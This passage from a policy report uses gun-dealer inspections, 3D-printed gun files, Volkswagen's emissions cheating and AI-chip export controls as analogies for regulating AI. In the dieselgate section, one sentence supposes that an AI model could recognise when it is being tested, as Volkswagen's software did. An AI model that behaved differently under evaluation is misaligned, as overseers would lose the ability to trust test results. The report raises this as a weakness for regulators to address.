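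People also disagree about what an inspector should do after finding a violation. The Biden administration adopted a zero-tolerance policy for dealers who willfully broke any of five of the most serious laws, such as the one against selling without a background check. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers guns, found that ATF revoked three times as many licenses in fiscal 2022 as in the year before, from a similar number of inspections. The Outdoor Wire's *ATF ‘Zero-Tolerance’ Report Shows Imperative of Trump’s Decision to Ditch Policy* reports that revocations rose from 88 in 2022 to 195 in 2024. It gives the industry's side and argues that many of the violations were correctable mistakes. In fiscal 2025, the year the Trump administration dropped the policy, inspectors recommended 83 revocations, and ATF separately reported completing six.

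Most violations are paperwork, as the industry points out. The most common one in 2025, cited 40,763 times, was failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns acquired and sold. Tracing depends entirely on these records, so ATF would have trouble finding out whether a dealer with careless books had sold to a criminal.

### Defense Distributed and the Liberator

All of this relies on a business selling a finished gun with a serial number. On May 5, 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas organization founded by Cody Wilson, published plans for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. On May 8 the State Department demanded that Wilson remove the plans, along with files for nine other gun components, because it considered sharing them publicly a violation of arms export law. Wilson complied, as *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* recounts.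 By Defense Distributed's count, people had already downloaded the Liberator plans more than 100,000 times in two days.

Popular Science (2013) reported that many of the downloads had gone through Mega, a file-hosting service in New Zealand, and that the file-sharing site Pirate Bay also had copies. Wilson told the magazine "we win" because so many copies were in circulation.

The download figure doesn't show how many guns were made, because many of those people were probably just curious, and making a gun from the file requires a printer. Viewed as a recall, though, the government's action must have recovered almost none of the copies, even though it came within three days, far faster than the FDA usually acts on a drug, and the publisher obeyed.

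### State lawsuits and an export rule

Defense Distributed sued, and in 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to let it publish. Several states then went to court to stop the files from going online. New Jersey's attorney general also sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey's crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026). The state's legislature then made it a crime to distribute computer code for 3D-printing guns to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains. This law applies channel control to a file, because the publisher, like a dealer, has to know who the customer is before supplying it.

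New Jersey has so far won its eight-year dispute with Defense Distributed over gun-printing files that anyone could have copied in 2013. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit accepted that computer code can be protected speech, an argument that people also make about model weights. But the company had not offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case in August 2026, according to Josh C's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

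The federal government now controls gun files through export law. In January 2020 it announced that it was moving many civilian firearms from the State Department's list of military items to the Commerce Department's export controls. Those controls normally exempt anything that has been published, including on a public website. That exemption would have covered gun files, so Commerce wrote an exception. Under the regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, export controls still apply to software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the main structural part), if someone posts it online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool.

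Anyone who wants to post a file for printing a gun openly needs the government's authorization, because people abroad could download it. But people remain free to communicate ideas about the technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security does not regulate transfers of gun software between Americans inside the United States, according to its *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020). The bureau expected about 6,000 extra license applications from the whole transfer of firearms to its control, and thought its existing staff could handle them. A court injunction kept gun files under the State Department's rules until May 26, 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021).

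The rule that now covers the Liberator files took effect eight years after they were published. It can still stop an established company from posting new designs on a public website, and those may matter more than the old ones if designs improve.

### Parts kits and *VanDerStok*

People can also make an unmarked gun from a kit. For years, companies sold kits with an unfinished frame or receiver. ATF did not count these as firearms, so the sellers did not have to add serial numbers or run background checks. Police and politicians call the resulting weapons ghost guns because there is no sales record to trace.

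In April 2022 ATF issued a rule that extended the definition of a firearm to kits and unfinished frames that a buyer can readily complete. It required commercial makers of these products to get a license, mark the products, and run background checks on customers. Manufacturers and others sued, arguing that the Gun Control Act did not cover these products. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on March 26, 2025.

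Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion was based on what people mean by a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains the Court's reasoning that people name man-made objects after their purpose, so an unfinished object can be a weapon if its intended function is obvious. The Court also found that some kits take about as much time and effort to make operable as a starter gun, which the Act names explicitly. The decision was narrow. The challengers had claimed that the rule conflicted with the Act in every application, so the Court needed to find only that the rule was valid for some kits, and it left open whether particular products fall outside the law.

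The Court also did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. On August 17, 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that it was unconstitutional because it violated the right to bear arms and was too vague, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). He blocked ATF from enforcing it against Defense Distributed, which publishes files and also makes some of the regulated products, and against members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, for some of the company's products.

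It is hard to tell whether the rule has reduced the number of ghost guns. Police recovered 92,702 privately made guns and submitted them to ATF for tracing between 2017 and 2023, about 4% of all traced crime guns, according to Everytown (2026). But that total covers more than five years before the rule took effect and little more than one year after it. It also counts guns printed from files together with those made from kits. The 4% share does suggest that most traced crime guns still passed through a licensed dealer at some point.

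The gun files are a limited guide to regulating published AI models. A rule on files can bind an identifiable publisher that would rather go to court than go into hiding. Defense Distributed took its files down when the government told it to, and has mostly fought the later restrictions in court. But such a rule does very little about people who already have copies.

The kits gave the government a second chance to control distribution because they are physical. A customer needs a new kit for every gun, and someone has to make and ship it. Running an AI model also takes hardware, but the comparison is limited because the reasoning in *VanDerStok* depended on the obvious purpose of a gun kit, whereas a computer that can run a dangerous model can run almost anything else.

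## Diesel cars: laboratory tests and checks on the road

Car regulators, unlike ATF's inspectors, test the product itself, by measuring its exhaust emissions. Even so, for about seven years Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test but exceeded the legal limit in ordinary driving.

The limit applied to nitrogen oxides, gases that form when an engine burns fuel and that damage health. A carmaker has to show that a new model meets the limit before selling it, which is a form of pre-market approval. In the laboratory test, the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. The version that Europe used from 1990 lasted 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometers at an average of 34 km/h, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). Because every detail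 was fixed, regulators could compare models, but carmakers also knew exactly what their cars would have to do. In the United States, carmakers run the tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats about 15% of them.

Volkswagen's software recognized when a car was being tested and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

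### Three cars in California

The study that exposed this began as an attempt to show that diesels could be clean. By 2011, European Commission researchers had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the legal limits when driven on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to convince European legislators that low emissions were feasible. Hoping to prove it, the ICCT commissioned West Virginia University to test diesels sold in the United States, where the limit was stricter. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the university's engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received $69,387.

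The money paid for tests of three cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, between March and May 2013. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in each car and drove it on highways, in cities and up and down hills. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, compared the results with the American limit:

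| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | No result | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hilly route |

The engineers ruled out a problem with the portable equipment by running the Passat in a laboratory belonging to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's pollution regulator, and measuring its exhaust with both the portable and the laboratory instruments. None of the cars had registered a fault. The BMW's results on the other routes also showed that a diesel could meet the limit in normal traffic.

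The researchers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches in cruise control. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for this pattern, and the researchers did not offer a general one. They confined their conclusions to the three cars.

### Admission and penalties

The engineers presented their data at a workshop in March 2014 and delivered the final report that May. CARB raised the matter with Volkswagen, which announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. The company's explanations did not satisfy the regulators, and CARB threatened to deny approval to a new 2016 model. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that the company had used a defeat device, the legal term for anything that disables a car's emissions controls. DieselNet's *US EPA, California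 notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes the device as a second engine calibration that Volkswagen meant to run only during certification tests. EPA made its accusation public on September 18.

Volkswagen had been selling the cars since 2008. About five years passed before anybody measured the excess emissions, and more than two more before the company explained them. EPA's first notice covered roughly 482,000 cars, and later notices added cars with larger engines, raising the American total to about 590,000. Volkswagen admitted to 11 million cars worldwide.

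EPA had sued Volkswagen before, over defeat devices in four of its 1973 models, and the company settled for $120,000, according to Carder and colleagues. This time Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and a $1.45 billion civil penalty. It also had to put $2.925 billion into a fund to offset the pollution and $2 billion into electric vehicles and charging. The two penalties come to about $7,200 for each affected car in the United States.

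### Buybacks in America, software updates in Europe

Unlike the owner of a dangerous toy, the driver of a dirty diesel has no strong reason to give it up in a recall, because the driver breathes little more of its exhaust than anyone else on the street. The American settlements dealt with this by paying owners. Most could sell the car back at a favorable price, end the lease early, or have the car repaired and receive compensation.

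Volkswagen and its Porsche subsidiary made payments connected with more than 88% of the cars, according to the *Federal Trade Commission's Final Status Report on Consumer Compensation* (2020). Among people who could choose whether to return their car and completed a claim, 86.2% returned it. The payments exceeded $9.5 billion, or close to $20,000 for each car they covered. Buying cars back also helped because repairs were slow to arrive. EPA and CARB rejected Volkswagen's proposed fix in January 2016, approved a first fix a year later for some 2015 models, and were still approving others in July 2018.

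Even a recall this thorough could not undo the pollution emitted before discovery. Suppose that a car lasts 15 years and pollutes at a constant rate, and that the remedy ended all excess pollution from the start of 2017. A car sold at the start of 2009 had by then polluted for eight years, so reaching 88% of such cars prevented 0.88 × 7/15, or about 41%, of the excess they would have emitted over their lives. For cars sold at the start of 2015, the same remedy prevented about 76%.

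The remedy in the European Union (EU) was much weaker. Volkswagen recalled more than 8 million cars there, but most European recalls, including those by other makers, only updated the software that controls the exhaust system. The European Court of Auditors found very few published tests of whether the updates worked. Automobile clubs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland had tested nine cars and found that emissions fell by 25% on average. Adding or replacing parts could cut them by 60 to 95%, but cost more.

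Nine cars is a small sample. But if the 25% figure is roughly right, a recall at the start of 2017 that reached every car sold at the start of 2009 would have prevented only about 12% of their lifetime emissions. The model of residual harm earlier in this reference treats a corrected copy as safe, which is wrong for these cars.

European governments were also reluctant to punish carmakers. By early 2019 no member state had penalized a carmaker for breaking the approval rules, although Volkswagen and its Audi subsidiary had agreed to pay €1.8 billion to two German states on other grounds. The Netherlands fined Volkswagen €450,000 for misleading consumers, the most that Dutch law allowed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened proceedings against seven governments that had no system of penalties or had not penalized Volkswagen.

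### Were other carmakers cheating?

After the scandal, eight European countries retested diesels of many brands. Almost all the recent models they tested exceeded the limit on the road, some more than tenfold. That doesn't prove that their makers had done what Volkswagen did, because emission controls can lose effectiveness in cold weather or on steep hills, and European law lets a carmaker switch them off when necessary to protect the engine.

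The EU's highest court later narrowed that exception to immediate risks of damage. The ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from diesel cars in Europe* applied the narrower definition to 1,400 controlled tests by government authorities. It found that emissions were high enough to make a prohibited device likely in 85% of tests on one generation of cars and 77% on the next. In about 42% of all the tests, they were high enough to make one almost certain. The ICCT inferred this from exhaust emissions, using thresholds it devised itself.

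In July 2026 several large carmakers won most of the first stage of a mass lawsuit in a London court over diesel emissions, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* names Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, and reports that the court found limited breaches, for which it may still award compensation.

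*Dieselgate 10 year anniversary*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, estimates that up to 19.1 million vehicles with defeat devices are probably still on European roads. That figure depends on the same disputed question of what counts as a defeat device.

### Europe's checks on cars already sold

Before 2015, European authorities relied almost entirely on approving new models. Carmakers could choose the company that tested their cars, and those companies depended on the fees. Tuch describes the same dependence on clients among financial gatekeepers. Most tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories, and carmakers could rehearse them as often as they liked. EUobserver found that national authorities had not looked for cheating software before the scandal, and several admitted that they did not check cars after sale.

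*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) made such checks compulsory from September 2020. Each country must do at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before, and never fewer than five. If a country does more than five, at least 20% of the required minimum must be emissions tests, with the rest covering matters such as safety. Authorities can demand access to a car's software and algorithms.

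The minimum number of tests is low. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands, which registered 455,158 cars and vans in 2016, would have to run 11 a year, three of them on emissions. The Commission's Joint Research Centre also runs a testing program, and planned to test 40 to 50 models a year. The Commission can fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle if national authorities have not already done so. That limit is far higher than the American penalties per car, but it is unclear whether the Commission will use the power.

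So far the checks have found little. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports no failures in the standard laboratory and road tests of 2023, and one car that failed a test of how well its emission controls last. But some gasoline cars emitted a lot of carbon monoxide under heavy load, and one diesel emitted a lot of nitrogen oxides at high altitude. In every case the cause was a control strategy that the national authority had checked and, in principle, approved, so inspectors can do little about the high emissions.

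A separate set of checks by makers, outside laboratories and approval authorities has found some failures. The Swedish Transport Agency's *In service conformity report 2025* lists several, including an extreme outlier that the agency was still investigating.

It is hard to know how thoroughly national governments apply the rules. The regulation required every member state to report on this by September 2025. The journalist Peter Teffer (2026) asked the European Commission for the reports in May 2026 and learned that only three countries had sent one. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), put forward in December 2025, would amend the regulation to simplify testing.

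Testing is cheap compared with the harm it can uncover. Portable equipment costs around €80,000, plus experts' fees and the hire of a car for each test. West Virginia University received about $23,000 per car, and at that rate testing 50 models would cost less than $1.2 million. That is very little for a government but may be too much for a small environmental group. The regulation allows recognized outside groups to contribute tests, but the auditors warned that the expense might keep them out. Roadside sensors are less accurate but cheaper, and they can pick out the worst cars for a proper test.

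### Predictable tests and cars that anyone can obtain

The Volkswagen case can be read as a failure in how cars were inspected. The EPA tested an average of 40 models a year between 2009 and 2013, while the Volkswagens were on sale, about as many as the Joint Research Centre now plans to test. Twice as many tests following the same routine would not have caught the cheating, because the cars' software would have recognized them too. Tests of AI models have the same weakness if the model can recognize that it is being tested.

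The opposite reading, that inspection worked, is also partly right. Once somebody drove the cars outside the laboratory, three were enough. Volkswagen had put the software in every car of the affected models, so the results from one Jetta applied to many others. Gun dealers are different, because ATF learns nothing about one shop from finding that another is honest. The engineers also did not need Volkswagen's cooperation. They had planned to work around Morgantown, West Virginia, and in northern Florida, but moved to southern California because they could find cars there.

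But the outside researchers needed a regulator's help to catch Volkswagen. They had a measurement they could not explain, much as European researchers had had since 2011, and no power to demand an answer. CARB had that power because Volkswagen needed its permission to sell the next year's cars. The FDA has similar power over drug makers. The discovery also involved luck, since the ICCT had gone looking for clean cars, and it would be optimistic to count on such luck again.

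Europe has since added a road test to its approval process, which has made new diesels much cleaner. Two earlier generations averaged roughly 800 and 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer on the road. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on the German market had passed the new test, which has a limit of 168 milligrams per kilometer. But this test also has known boundaries. It does not cover aggressive driving or temperatures below minus 7°C, and the auditors warned that makers might design cars to be clean only within those boundaries. Surprise tests outside them are the obvious answer, and the Joint Research Centre's high-altitude test shows why they are worth doing.

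Controlling dealers would not have caught the problem. Even if a showroom had checked every customer's identity and turned away anyone with a criminal record, its cars would have polluted just as much. The buyers were not trying to misuse the cars, and many had presumably paid extra for what Volkswagen advertised as "clean diesel".

Some owners do cause the problem themselves, by tampering with their emissions controls to improve performance or avoid an expensive repair. A car without its particulate filter can emit 20 to 50 times as much soot and other fine particles as one whose filter works. Testing a sample of each model will not find these cars, because only the individual car is at fault. Authorities would have to check cars one by one, but when the auditors reported in 2019, Europe's periodic roadworthiness inspections did not have to measure nitrogen oxides or particulates.

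## Export licences for AI chips

The United States blocks sales of some AI chips to China because of who would use them and for what. The chips themselves have no defect, unlike a diesel car with cheating software. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. US officials fear that Chinese companies would use these chips to train models that help with weapons, espionage or cyberattacks.

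The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also regulates gun files, began controlling exports of advanced chips on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It tightened the rules a year later. Companies must apply to the bureau for a license to export chips above certain performance limits. Until January 2026, the bureau reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, meaning it expected to refuse them.

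The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that a seller also needs a license to supply a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The restrictions still apply after a chip's first sale, so a foreign owner who resells it may need a license too.

Nearly every company that handles the chips therefore becomes a gatekeeper. Nvidia, the companies that build its chips into servers, and the distributors that sell those servers all have to decide whether a customer is genuine. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories that make chips and the companies that package and test them. Unless the government has approved or authorized a chip's designer, these companies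 must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted one for data centers, and they can overcome that presumption only in certain ways.

Chips suit this kind of control better than most products because they are physical and few companies can make them. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes, so American prosecutors can do little about many of the people who profit. Kraakman thought enlisting gatekeepers made sense when wrongdoers are hard to punish directly, as they are here. But the gatekeepers earn money on every chip they supply, as the opioid distributors did on every pill. And unlike a pill, a chip that reaches China can be used for years, and nobody can recall it.

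### Estimating how many chips reached China

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, estimated how much computing power smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. It counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic, because one of Nvidia's newest chips can do the work of more than two H100s. Its median estimate was 660,000, and it was 90% confident that the true figure lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

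Judging by Epoch AI's ratios, China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by buying chips legally or making its own. Adding the estimated 660,000 that were smuggled brings the total to about 1.9 million, so smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power. That share would be about a fifth at the low end of the smuggling estimate and more than half at the high end.

The estimate combines two counts, one of which covers chips leaving lawful supply chains. For that count, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of these come from two cases, one involving the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and the other the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the Nvidia processors the company had imported, at least 136,000, and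 the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia had cataloged at its sites. The other 50,000 may not be in China.

Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. It then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about 25% is detected. It based that figure on research into tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. The rate for chips may be higher than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender can expose all their earlier shipments. But nobody has measured it, and Epoch's text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note on its method puts the upper limit at 60%.

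Most of the uncertainty in this count comes from the detection rate. At a rate of 25%, the median result of 530,000 means that about 130,000 had been detected. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million if the true rate were 10%, but only about 160,000 if it were 80%.

The other count is of chips on sale inside China. One newspaper investigation found more than 70 distributors, and another found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of sellers by plausible annual sales, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Sales per dealer are very uncertain. Many sellers handled dozens of chips a month, while one reportedly sold $400 million worth during a few months of 2025. Seventy dealers would account for 70,000 chips a year if they averaged 1,000 each, or 350,000 if they averaged 5,000. The median estimate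 from this count was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Every smuggled chip must leave a lawful supply chain and reach a user in China, so the counts should agree, and they roughly do. Averaging them produced the final estimate and narrowed the range. It is hard to know how much of that narrowing is justified, because averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent, and some of the same smuggled chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. For example, the *Financial Times* investigation behind part of the resale count repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's servers.

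Earlier estimates were lower but well within the range. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, projected a figure for 2025 from their work. The table converts the estimates to H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

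| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in computing power but only 23% higher in number of chips, because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newest. The three estimates also share inputs, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's count of resales uses CNAS's assumptions about dealers, so a mistake in CNAS's work would affect all three.

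C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for individual cases. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Both sums are far smaller than the billions of dollars involved in the largest criminal case. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, so they are better evidence of who gets the chips than of how many reach China.

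### Supermicro, Megaspeed and the cost of enforcement

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three Supermicro employees with smuggling servers to China. At least $2.5 billion worth of servers went to an intermediary company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total got there. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group allegedly deceived an American inspector. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a broker has admitted breaking the export rules, while Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges.

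Taiwan brought its own case in August, indicting nine people for allegedly helping to cover up illegal exports of servers. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If these allegations are true, the controls failed partly because employees of the companies responsible for applying them helped hide violations. This can happen even at a company with a strict policy if an employee can earn more by breaking it.

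Epoch AI puts the resale price of smuggled chips at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so smugglers and dealers would share between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, before expenses, on servers that cost $2.5 billion. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025 and describes the agency that polices the trade as running on a fraction of the money involved. In one of the newer cases, the authorities accuse a California business owner of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

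Enforcement can also be slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, according to a government statement reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Commerce agents and Singapore police then inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested Commerce may have waited to avoid upsetting relations with China.

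Megaspeed was a very large Nvidia customer. C4ADS cites press reports that it imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. The authorities have not proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Nvidia was the company best placed to ask questions about Megaspeed, but it was also earning billions from those sales.

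### Laboratory tests and remote users

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to export some chips to China lawfully. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau judges licence applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100. In return, exporters must meet conditions that add inspection to channel control.

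Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says. The laboratory can test a sample of its own choosing. Since all chips of a given model share a design, a small sample should reveal a model that exceeds the limits, much as testing one Volkswagen Jetta revealed the software in many others. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale, but it earns a fee for each job, as Europe's car-testing companies did. One difference is that the bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

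This test happens before export, so it is closer to pre-market approval than to post-market inspection. It can stop a licensed exporter from misdescribing a chip, but it doesn't stop smugglers, who don't apply for licences.

The rule also sets conditions on how the chips are used after the sale. A buyer in China has to run identity checks on people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter has to give the bureau a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Buyers that rent out the chips must not transfer the weights of models trained on them to users not named on the license, unless the bureau agrees. These conditions cover the right information, but much of it comes from a company in China, where American officials have limited power to check it.

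Other conditions limit the quantity exported. For each type of chip, exports to China can total no more than half the computing power that the maker has supplied to customers in the United States. The bureau expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one closely.

### Renting chips outside China

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The bureau had decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 660,000 estimate leaves out rented chips in other countries, so it covers only part of the American computing power Chinese companies could use.

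The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted these rentals from November 19. An exporter now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center in any country if it knows the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold for one data center, or several that operate as one, as 12 million units of a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

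A data center that starts serving these customers later also needs a license, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. Data centers already serving them have 90 days to get one, until mid-February 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Chips going to American companies or their subsidiaries in those countries are exempt from this requirement. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a control on model weights that the government never enforced.

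The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A future government could reverse it as easily as this one reversed the AI Diffusion Rule. ABC News reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would put controls on remote access into law.

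In some ways a data center makes a better gatekeeper than a chip exporter, because it can be a chaperone in Kraakman's sense and cut customers off as soon as it discovers a problem. Nobody can do that with a smuggled chip. Restricting rentals therefore carries a real risk of making matters worse, if companies that lose access to rented chips buy smuggled ones instead. The bureau could reduce that risk by licensing some rentals and monitoring them, which the rule allows because the bureau will judge each application individually.

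The rule depends on data centers and exporters finding out who owns their customers, which can be difficult. C4ADS studied Megaspeed's corporate records and could say only that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, and most exporters will investigate less thoroughly. Some of the trade begins in the United States. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies based there had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

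### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying that nobody has diverted them after sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and negotiators are now considering it for the annual defense bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) writes that the final text should appear in December.

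The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and a lot of freedom in how to do it. The strictest option would be to require chips that signal their location. The department could also require inspections of the buyer's site or statements from the companies. Company statements would add little, since the controls already depend on companies telling the truth.

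The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Feasibility is hard to judge from one side's account of a private conversation, though the association has an obvious interest in avoiding the expense.

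Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. This criticism is fair because Volkswagen's cars passed a test that never varied, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly deceived an inspector.

In the residual-harm model, tracking would raise the chance of detection and shorten the delay, but the share of copies that a correction can reach would stay close to zero because tracking would not bring any chips back. It would help most against repeat customers. The alleged Supermicro scheme grew over time, so an alert about the first missing servers could have prevented most of the later shipments.

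### Do the controls still work?

Supporters of the controls can point to the high price of smuggled chips. If a Chinese company has to pay twice as much for a chip, its budget buys half as many. The price also suggests that Chinese-made chips are not yet a good substitute, because few companies would pay double and risk losing their supplier if a local product were just as good. China also still has relatively little computing power. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is about 3% of the world total and a third of China's, which implies that China has about 9% of the world's AI computing power, even counting smuggled chips. The controls may not be the only reason, but Chinese companies would surely have bought more chips without them.

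Critics can point to 2025, when smuggling increased after the United States tightened its rules. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the earlier limits, and China had imported almost $18 billion worth. That April, the United States began requiring a licence for the H20. Smugglers then brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips by July, according to the *Financial Times*, and most of those that Epoch AI counts were a much faster model than the H20.

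The smuggled chips may even have been better value. Dividing Epoch AI's dollar figures by its estimates of computing power gives about $82,000 per H100-equivalent for the legal H20s and $23,000 for the smuggled chips. This exaggerates the difference, because H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, not memory, which was one of the H20's strengths. Still, the markup on smuggled chips does not show how they compare in value with the chips Chinese companies could buy legally.

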